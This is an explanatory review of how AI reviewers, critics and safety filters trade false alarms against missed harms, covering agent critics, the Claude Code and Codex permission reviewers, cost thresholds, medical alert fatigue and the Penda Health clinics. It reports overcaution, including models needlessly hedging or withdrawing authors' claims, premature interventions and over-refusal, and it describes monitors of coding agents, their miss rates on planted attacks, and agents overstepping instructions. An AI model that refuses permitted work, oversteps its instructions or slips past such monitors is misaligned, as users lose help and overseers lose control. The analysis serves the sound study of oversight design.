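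The number of unsupported qualifications the models added depended strongly on the request. They added almost none when asked only to polish the text, and the most when asked to address concerns a reviewer was likely to raise. In another test, models wrote a critical review of the paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, three GPT models had withdrawn between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

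Two PhD students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers and agreed that 36 told a careful reader nothing new, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. Still, when Liao and colleagues asked another model to delete only the qualifications, the AI reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though the loss of other content may explain part of the fall. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's versions for reviewers harder to read than its polished versions.

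The students also examined 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites, most of which an automatic check had marked as withdrawn. They agreed that 18 really were withdrawn. They judged 13 of these withdrawals warranted and one unnecessary, and disagreed or reached no firm verdict on the other four. The students never agreed that the paper's results supported a withdrawn claim. Eight of the 18 claims were overstated or contradicted by the results, and another eight were explanations of a result that the results neither proved nor refuted.

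An evaluator who treated the authors' wording as correct would have counted all 18 withdrawals as damage, even though most of them improved the paper. However, GPT-6 Astra saw only one paragraph each time, so it couldn't check a claim against the rest of the evidence. One paper reported readability scores showing that the summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their subject more than others did. The model replaced this conclusion with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

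## What happens when a reviewer interrupts an agent during a task?

An agent builds each action on earlier ones, so an interruption can change everything that follows, whereas a mistaken objection to a single answer can spoil only that answer. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to say which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at the first step, but a critic objected, so it ran a search instead. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering.

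Long tasks also give a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 actions in a task, and each acceptable action has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the share of clean runs that the reviewer wrongly stops at least once is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

A false-alarm rate of 1% per action therefore becomes 39% per run. To wrongly stop only 5% of clean runs, the reviewer would need a rate of about 0.1% per action.

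Real checks are rarely independent. A reviewer that wrongly flags one kind of command will probably do so each time the agent uses it. The false alarms therefore cluster in fewer runs, though the average is still one for every two runs.

An evaluator can avoid assuming independence between steps by measuring whole runs. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) define the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs that a reviewer flags at any step. To set a threshold, they record the highest suspicion score in each of a set of past successful runs, then choose a threshold that few of these scores exceed. By their formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the reviewer will flag no more than 5% of successful runs needs at least 59 past successful runs. For a limit of 1%, the minimum rises to 299. The guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the earlier ones.

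Some studies of agent safety count false alarms by run. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) counts a harmless task as a false alarm if a defense causes even one needless refusal. By this measure, a defense called MAGE had false alarms on three of ten database tasks, two of ten terminal tasks and none of 30 others. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an evaluation of rule-based monitors that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

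### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer trained a small critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. This means that, given a random example from a failed run and one from a successful run, it assigns the failed one a higher risk score about 94% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks examples, not how many good runs it will interrupt at a particular threshold or what the agent will do afterward.

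The critic interrupted the agent when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task. In one design, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the action went ahead and the agent received a warning that it might lead to failure. Each design was tested with the critic's raw scores and with scores adjusted to reduce overconfidence, making four versions in total.

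The study tested three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require combining several facts, GAIA has research tasks for AI assistants, and ALFWorld simulates household chores.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic (worst to best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
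| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 percentage points even with the best version, while GLM lost nothing with its best version and under four points with its worst. No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The only clear gains came on ALFWorld, where most runs fail anyway. In Apple's tests on customer service tasks, review produced a large gain in one field and little change in the other two.

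The best ALFWorld result, a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen, is weak evidence. Its *p*-value is 0.014, but the result comes from the best of four versions. If that figure is uncorrected, like those in the paper's tables, correcting for four attempts would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of direction, not as a precise estimate.

#### Why the accuracy didn't help

The critic often interrupted the agent on questions it could answer without help. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, and the critic interrupted the agent at least three times on 78. At least 36 of those 78 must therefore have been questions that Qwen got right on its own. The agent usually still answered such questions correctly after being interrupted. Overall, the interruptions turned 11 right answers wrong and seven wrong answers right, a difference that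 could easily be due to chance.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Qwen's success rate ranged from 43% to 54% across six thresholds between 40% and 90%, compared with 57% when it worked alone. Interrupting at random, about as often as the critic did, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. The critic's ability to predict failure therefore helped little when its predictions were used to decide when to interrupt.

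More detailed criticism had opposite effects on two agents. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written for the specific task raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. MiniMax also tended to get stuck. The share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% without the critic to 46.1% with it.

On HotPotQA, the critic did all of its damage on questions that the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps if left alone. Letting the critic interrupt only after the fifth step raised Qwen's success there slightly, to 53%, which was still below 57%. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the critic's benefit, and success was 4.3% when the system undid actions and 5.8% when it added warnings. Early interruptions can therefore be the most harmful on short tasks and the most useful on long ones.

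AI models may also tend to interrupt too soon in other settings. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models and people watched a student work on brain teasers and decided when to step in. On the six puzzles that the student would have solved unaided, the models intervened 72% of the time and people 37%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few puzzles.

#### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small pilot before turning a critic on, to check whether the agent's failure rate is above the break-even error rate.

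In their pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent alone failed about 89% of the time. The critic rescued about 12% of the failing runs and spoiled about 56% of the successful ones. The break-even error rate is:

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82

Since 89% is above 82%, the critic should help. The predicted change in success is:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

That is a gain of about 4.5 percentage points, even though the critic spoiled more than half of the successful runs.

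The paper also explains the ALFWorld gains by a simpler condition, that *d*/*r* is below 1, where *d* is the damage rate and *r* is the recovery rate. But in the pilot that ratio is 0.56/0.12, or about 4.7. The condition holds only if *d* and *r* are counts of runs. If each task ran three times, as in most of the paper's experiments, the rates correspond to nine spoiled runs out of 16 and 16 rescued runs out of 134. The ratio of spoiled to rescued runs is then 9/16, or 0.56, which is below 1. An operator who applied the simpler condition to the rates would have rejected the critic in the one setting where it helped.

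With 16 rescues and nine spoiled runs, the pilot was too small to rule out chance (McNemar's test gives a *z* of 1.4). Undoing actions raised success by up to 4.7 points in the pilot, but by only 1.1 or 2.1 points across the full set of 202 tasks, depending on whether the critic's scores were adjusted. A pilot is better at detecting large losses, because a fall of 26 points, like MiniMax's, would mean 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks.

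Operators shouldn't use the paper's rates for particular agents. The paper reports a damage-to-recovery ratio of 7.3:1 for MiniMax, but its published counts show 62 spoiled runs and 61 rescued ones, which is about 1:1 in counts and 3:1 in rates. The same counts imply that MiniMax succeeded in only 26% of runs without the critic, far below its measured success on HotPotQA and GAIA.

#### Why perfect prediction gains so little

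Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much a critic could improve results if it interrupted only the runs that would otherwise fail. Such a critic could not make a successful run fail, so its gain would be the failure rate times the recovery rate.

On HotPotQA, the estimated gains were 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Qwen failed on 43% of questions, so even perfectly aimed interruptions would prevent only about 18% of its failures, compared with 11% for MiniMax. An agent warned that its run will fail still may not know what to do instead, and if it lacks a fact or a skill, it will probably fail again.

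Running each task twice and keeping the better result would gain more than interrupting the agent, between 6.7 and 11 points, because nothing disturbs a run that is going well. That estimate assumes a judge that always picks the better run, and the method doubles the work. With the critic as the judge, scores rose 1.5 points for GLM and fell 2.6 for Qwen, based on only 19 tasks where the two runs had different outcomes.

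These limits apply to undoing an action and to simple warnings, but a critic that explains what is wrong with an action might rescue many more runs.

### Critics trained on single actions

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to judge each action an agent takes. They first had a group of models judge each action separately, rather than labeling every action by how the run ended. The models checked for invented information, broken rules and wrong tools, sometimes with access to the correct sequence of actions. The critics then learned to reach and explain the same verdicts using only the information available to the agent at that point.

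The training greatly reduced false alarms. When GPT-4.1 acted as critic with only a prompt, 46.8% of the actions it judged were correct but flagged, and 24.0% were correct and passed. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 46.8 / (46.8 + 24.0), or 66%. The same calculation gives 18% for the smaller trained critic and 15% for the larger one. The trained critics' rates are still high for a long task. If the larger critic checked 20 correct actions and its false alarms were independent of each other, it would raise at least one in about 96% of runs.

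The next table shows average results across four kinds of customer service task, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. The last column is the share of tasks the agent solved on all four attempts.

| Critic | Average success | Solved four times out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9% | 6.3% |
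| CAST, smaller | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST, larger | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The prompted critics all lowered the agent's success rate. The trained critics left the average success rate almost unchanged but made the agent more consistent. Suppose an agent solves each of two tasks half of the time. If a critic makes it always solve the first and never solve the second, average success stays at 50%, but the share of tasks solved in four out of four attempts rises from about 6% to 50%. The larger CAST critic produced a similar pattern, so unless the change is due to chance, the agent must have become less likely to solve some tasks.

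Saeidi and colleagues report that the agent corrected 82% to 88% of faulty actions after the critics' feedback, but they don't count the correct actions or successful runs that the critics spoiled. Their other results show some damage. They trained two agents to work with the critics and tested each with and without one on the four kinds of task. Adding the critic raised average success in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. The share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose in two comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in five. Two of the four task sets have 20 tasks or fewer, so some of these changes are probably noise.

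### Reviewers that approve or block coding agents' actions

Reviewers of coding agents are mainly meant to prevent harm, so stopping a dangerous action can be worthwhile even if the task then fails. False alarms still add up over a long session, and companies have published some false-alarm rates.

Claude Code's reviewer first runs a quick check that errs toward blocking. If this check flags an action, a slower one reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. When Anthropic introduced the system, it tested the first check on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions and found a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4%, but the miss rate on real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions rose from 6.6% to 17%. There were only 52 such cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

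If a session had 50 harmless actions and false alarms were independent, the first check alone would interrupt about 99% of sessions at least once, and both checks together would interrupt about 18%. The agent can retry after a block, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code prompts the user, or ends the run if no user is available. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but an agent that retries a blocked action in a similar form may well be blocked again for the same reason.

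OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks far fewer actions. In an example based on internal use, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no review. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops to ask the user. At that rate, a run of 50 actions would have about a 3% chance of a denial, whether correct or mistaken.

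| Reviewer and test | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code at launch, real actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Claude Code at launch, synthetic data leaks | – | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks (independent test) | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Code, August 2026, planted dangerous commands | – | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026, synthetic attacks | – | 7% |
| Codex, real actions outside the sandbox | at most about 0.9% | – |
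| Codex, synthetic cases of overstepping | – | 9.7% |
| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | – | 0.7% |
| Codex, hard monitoring test | – | 3.9% |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which product is better. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of reviewed actions that its reviewer denied, which includes correct denials. The hard monitoring test counts a success if the reviewer would reject any action in a run. Each check is another chance to reject an action, so more checks per run make both successes and false alarms more likely.

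The independent test shows how much the rates depend on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up "stale" jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The reviewer judged 160 actions, blocking 22 of the 69 safe ones and allowing 64 of the 91 unsafe ones. Across all 253 actions that changed something, including those the system allows without this review, the false-alarm rate was 19.8% and the miss rate was 81.0%. Ji and colleagues chose requests near the limits of what the user had authorized, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

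The reviewer became stricter when more was at stake. From low-risk to high-risk settings, the overall false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%. In tasks that involved restarting services, the agent retried blocked commands one by one, which led to more blocks, so a single disagreement could add several false alarms. Even so, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for that group and from 29.7% to 32.8% overall.

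By August 2026, Anthropic had better evidence about misses. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic also strengthened the reviewer after the safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Later versions of Claude Code start in this mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

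The August announcement gives no new false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether the stronger reviewer also blocks more harmless actions. The closest figure comes from a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones. At the original false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would affect 10% of sessions if each had about 26 independent checks.

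## How should a missed harm be weighed against a false alarm?

A reviewer should flag an item when letting it through would cost more, on average, than flagging it. Let *p* be the probability that the item is harmful, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the item through costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is therefore better when:

pM > (1 − p)F, which gives p > F / (F + M)

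If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a request is a 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, probability of harm. The reviewer should then flag a request even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat someone for a disease they may not have. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same threshold for them and notes that the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. One way to find it is to ask how many false alarms a person would accept for each catch. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's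 threshold is 10%, so missing a cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The rule works only if the reviewer's probabilities are accurate. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted risk by 10. The ranking of patients stays the same, and so does any score based on ranking, but a patient with a 40% risk is told 4% and declines the biopsy. Similarly, a filter can rank requests well and still flag far too many or too few if its operator treats its raw scores as probabilities.

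### Net benefit

In 2006, the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit, which puts catches and false alarms on one scale. In counts, it is:

net benefit = catches − false alarms × F / M

Net benefit is measured in harmful requests caught. A net benefit of 44 means the filter is worth as much as one that stops 44 harmful requests and raises no false alarms. Using no filter gives a net benefit of zero.

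In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests are harmful and a filter catches 95 of them. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and the filter raises 5,000 false alarms, its net benefit is 95 − 5,000/99, or about 44. With 10,000 false alarms, the net benefit is 95 − 10,000/99, or about −6, so the operator would do better with no filter. The table shows the net benefit for other ratios and includes the option of blocking every request.

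| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | 95 catches, 5,000 false alarms | 95 catches, 10,000 false alarms | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | −461 | −1,016 | −111,000 |
| 99 | 1% | 44 | −6 | −10,000 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 90 | 85 | −901 |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 94.5 | 94 | 0 |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 95 | 95 | 99 |

People don't have to agree on an exact ratio to use this method. The filter with 5,000 false alarms is worth having if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who sets the ratio at 100 and someone who sets it at 10,000 can both support it. Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing the options across the whole range of ratios reasonable people might hold. They also suggest subtracting the burden of the test, which for a reviewer model would be the extra computation and delay.

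A filter is better than no filter only when its precision is above the threshold. The filter with 5,000 false alarms has a precision of 1.9%, and the one with 10,000 has 0.9%.

Net benefit can also distinguish between filters with the same F1. The original, stricter and more lenient filters in the earlier example of 200 requests all had an F1 of 0.76. If a miss is as bad as fewer than about 1.6 false alarms, the lenient filter has the highest net benefit, and above that ratio the stricter one does. Above a ratio of 61, blocking all 200 requests is better still, because a quarter of them were harmful. An operator who chooses a setting by its net benefit on a test set should therefore first adjust the results to the real base rate.

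An operator choosing between two settings of the same reviewer only has to compare the differences in false alarms and misses. Claude Code's second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions and raised misses from 6.6% to 17% of dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then in a million actions the second check would prevent about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 10 more dangerous actions. The check is worth adding unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could easily be worse than that if a false alarm causes one retry and the dangerous action deletes a company's only copy of its data.

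### Pricing the damage done by correctors

A corrector's errors need a price too. Zhang proposes a weight, λ (lambda), for the cost of spoiling a right answer relative to the value of fixing a wrong one. Leaving out the cost of computation, which has its own weight in the proposal, the value of a review is:

answers fixed − λ × answers spoiled

Zhang's experiments use only λ = 1, which is the same as measuring accuracy. But we can calculate from the published counts how high λ could go before each review did more harm than good. This break-even value is the number of answers fixed divided by the number spoiled.

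| Model and task | Fixed | Spoiled | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school math | 381 | 44 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal claims | 301 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal claims | 213 | 49 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school math | 130 | 44 | 3.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, questions about a passage | 96 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, questions about a passage | 122 | 159 | 0.8 |

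All but the last of these reviews raised accuracy, but an operator who gives one spoiled answer the same weight as five fixed ones would keep only the first two.

The weight λ also changes the break-even error rate, which becomes λ*d* / (*r* + λ*d*). In the earlier example, with a recovery rate *r* of 40% and a damage rate *d* of 5%, the break-even rate was about 11%. If λ is 5, it rises to 38%.

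Two reasons to set λ above 1 are that people may trust an answer more after a review and that whoever wrote a correct answer has no reason to check it again. A single weight is still incomplete, because it ignores miscorrections.

### What belongs in each cost

A miss matters more when the harm is severe or hard to undo, and when a block would have prevented more of it. Vickers and colleagues illustrate the last point with a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, so it is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

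A filter's miss also matters less when people could get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but nine in ten people the filter blocks would get the same help elsewhere. Blocking then prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the probability of harm needed to justify it rises from 1% to about 9%. Anthropic's account of the June bypass of Fable 5's filters, in which weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, implies that a miss of this kind did little extra harm.

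A false alarm can do more harm than the usual example, an annoyed user, suggests. In medicine, leaving out advice can be as dangerous as giving bad advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of harm, using 100 cases built from real consultations in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for the harm of taking them and the harm of leaving them out. The researchers then scored the advice of 20 general and medical language models and four clinical search tools.

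Wu and colleagues found that following the models' medical advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a critical test. They also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. A reviewer that blocked every answer would do equally badly if the patient got no other help.

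That condition matters because a real doctor who gets a refusal will usually look somewhere else. The scoring was also strict about omissions, often counting an action as missing if the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. The severe share should be less affected, because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

An operator also can't use the benchmark's weights as a measure of how bad each error is. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors in the ratio 1:8:24, but they chose this ratio because it kept the ranking of the models stable, not because they had estimated that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

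A model can look safe on average and still withhold a lot from one group of people, because harmful omissions can be concentrated in particular subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm done by what a medical answer leaves out, from 0 to 4. On nine questions in its "harm reduction" category, the published scores average 1.8 for GPT-5.2 and 0.7 for Anthropic's Opus. On ten questions in another category, they average 0.7 and 0.5. Most of these scores rest on a single answer, so the comparison is rough.

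Blocking security work can do similar hidden harm. If a filter stops a programmer from finding a flaw in their own software, an attacker may find it first, and the false alarm has then caused the kind of harm the filter exists to prevent. This limits how much worse a miss can be than a false alarm. If one false alarm in 1,000 leads to a harm as bad as a miss, a miss can't be more than 1,000 times as bad as the average false alarm.

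### When people stop heeding alerts

False alarms can also make correct alerts less useful. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a decline in doctors' responsiveness to a type of alert as they see it repeatedly. It adds that fatigue from one type can spread to others.

Suppose human moderators decide whether to act on each flag from the filter with 5,000 false alarms. If they are so used to false alarms that they let through half of the 95 harmful requests, the net benefit at a ratio of 99 falls from 44 to about −3, even though the filter is as accurate as before.

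For decades, hospitals have warned prescribers about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and prescribers dismiss most of these warnings. Prescribers at two large academic medical centers overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as "very severe".

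An override rate is different from a false-alarm rate, and a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests that prescribers were mostly right to dismiss the alerts. Nearly half of all the alerts were about the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

Some overrides are dangerous, however. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices where prescribers accepted only 40% of alerts, even though the designers had already screened them to minimize unimportant ones. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode the most, and judged 68% appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart. Because the sample came from the heaviest overriders, the share of dangerous overrides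 among all prescribers could well be lower.

#### The Penda Health clinics

The most detailed evidence on how professionals respond to an AI reviewer comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its reviewer, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes and point out possible mistakes, but the clinician makes every decision.

The first version of the system gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians requested advice. The advice fully or partly removed a risk in 118 visits and contained a harmful recommendation in 115. Clinicians adopted the harmful recommendation at least in part in 67 of those 115 visits (58%), but followed only about 22% of the beneficial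 advice.

With these counts, the tool did more good than harm if a new risk is given less than about 1.8 times the weight of a risk removed. The new risks may have been the milder ones, since the physicians rated only 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns, and many of those endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

Clinicians probably ignored some of the advice because they had lost trust in the tool. In a parallel study, clinicians said they lost confidence in it when its answers didn't fit local conditions, for example when it suggested a drug the clinic didn't have.

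Penda then rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background and show a green, yellow or red signal. Only red interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before going on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the threshold was hard to set. Early versions turned red whenever part of a patient's history was missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda made the rule more lenient.

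In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts ended 35–40% of visits with a problem still marked red, about the same share as colleagues whose alerts were hidden. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. Their share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Much of a reviewer's benefit can therefore depend on how its operator introduces it.

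Outside physicians rated a sample of the 39,849 visits in this study and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool instead of 13.0, which is a real burden at a busy clinic. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red for treatment and in 34% of those that ended on green, so many errors were missed even when the signal was reassuring. These ratings are noisy because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

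*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial, run between April and July 2025, that assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favored the AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is also consistent with no effect. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Clinicians with the AI recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans in their notes, and the typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

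A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts from the trial. They judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel considered their choice justified in 28.4%. Bad alerts can't explain most of the failure to follow the advice fully. A correct alert can still seem not worth the time when patients are waiting, and clinicians in the trial, unlike those in the earlier study, were given no extra incentives to use the tool.

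### When people can check only some of the answers

The cost threshold assumes that a reviewer can flag as many items as it likes. If people have to read what it flags, their time sets the limit, and the question becomes which items they should read first. The obvious choice is to start with those most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes time on errors that nobody can fix. They rank each answer by:

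review value = risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

For example, an answer that overstates the scope of a finding may be 90% likely to be wrong, but the correct version is hard to determine. With the paper's weights, its review value is 0.9 × 0.09 × 2, or about 0.16. Another answer may have a 60% chance of containing a wrong number, which a reviewer could correct from the source table. Its review value is 0.6 × 1 × 1, or 0.6, so it goes first.

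Park and colleagues tested the two rankings on 720 answers, half of them wrong, about financial reports and scientific claims, with time to review only 144. Nearly all the answers selected by each ranking were wrong. But about 102 of those selected by review value could be corrected using the available evidence, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

Under the new ranking, however, the share of errors left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%, because the most serious errors were often hard to repair. In a breakdown of one run, the ranking left all 60 overstated findings unread. The researchers planted the errors and chose the weights by hand. When they raised the weights for ease of repair by a fixed amount, the ranking's advantage disappeared.

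The main measure also gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer that can't be repaired. That makes sense for a service that has to answer, but a safety reviewer can often just block the answer. For dangerous content, ease of repair should therefore matter much less than severity.

### Do catastrophic harms justify many false alarms?

Supporters of strict filters argue that a successful attack with a biological weapon could be many millions of times as bad as a refused question about school biology, so a filter may be worth having even if almost all of its alarms are false. Fable 5's deliberately broad launch filters reflected a similar view.

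Taken literally, this argument would justify blocking everything. In the example of a million requests, blocking everything beats the filter with 5,000 false alarms once a miss is more than about 199,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Supporters can avoid this conclusion by counting the probability of the catastrophe as well as its size. Suppose the catastrophe would be a billion times as bad as a false alarm, but only one missed request in 100,000 would lead to it. A miss is then 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm on average. At that ratio, the filter is clearly worth having, and blocking everything is about as good as doing nothing.

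Critics of strict filters say that comparisons leave out most of the harm false alarms cause. A company can count blocked requests, but a novelist's lost minute and a nurse's unanswered question about a dose each add one to the total. Wu and colleagues make a related point about medical AI when they ask "compared with what?", since access to specialists is limited and doing nothing also harms people. Their benchmark supports this for medical advice, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot's refusal leaves someone without help.

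Critics also argue that blocked users will move to tools with no filters. This would make false alarms worse, because harmless users who leave lose whatever protection the filter gave them. It would also make misses matter less, because blocking malicious users prevents nothing if they get what they want elsewhere. Supporters can answer that the unfiltered tool may be less capable, and that delay and extra effort will stop some attackers.

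Most of this is empirical. Researchers could measure how many blocked users switch and to what, how much a guarded model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and what happens to people whose medical or security questions go unanswered. Anthropic's published flag rates measure none of this, because they count what the filter did and not what the user did next. Until someone collects this data, both sides are partly guessing at *M* and *F*.

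Other parts of the dispute are about values, and no measurement will settle them. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about how many certain small losses to accept to avoid a tiny chance of disaster, and about who should bear those losses. For example, a strict biology filter protects everyone a little, but biologists bear most of the losses from its false alarms.

The case for tolerating many false alarms seems strongest where the harm is extreme and irreversible and the model would give an attacker something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. It is much weaker for ordinary medical questions, where omissions already make up most of the severe errors. A single ratio for weighing missed harms against false alarms across a whole chatbot would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

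## How can false alarms be cut without letting more harm through?

A remedy for false alarms works only if it lowers the false-alarm rate without lowering recall. Raising the threshold, the score at which a filter flags an item, reduces false alarms, but the filter then misses more harm.

A ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic") shows this exchange. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. Suppose the three filters in the earlier example of 200 requests are really one filter at three thresholds:

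| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 1.3% | 64% |
| Original | 10.0% | 80% |
| Stricter | 18.7% | 96% |

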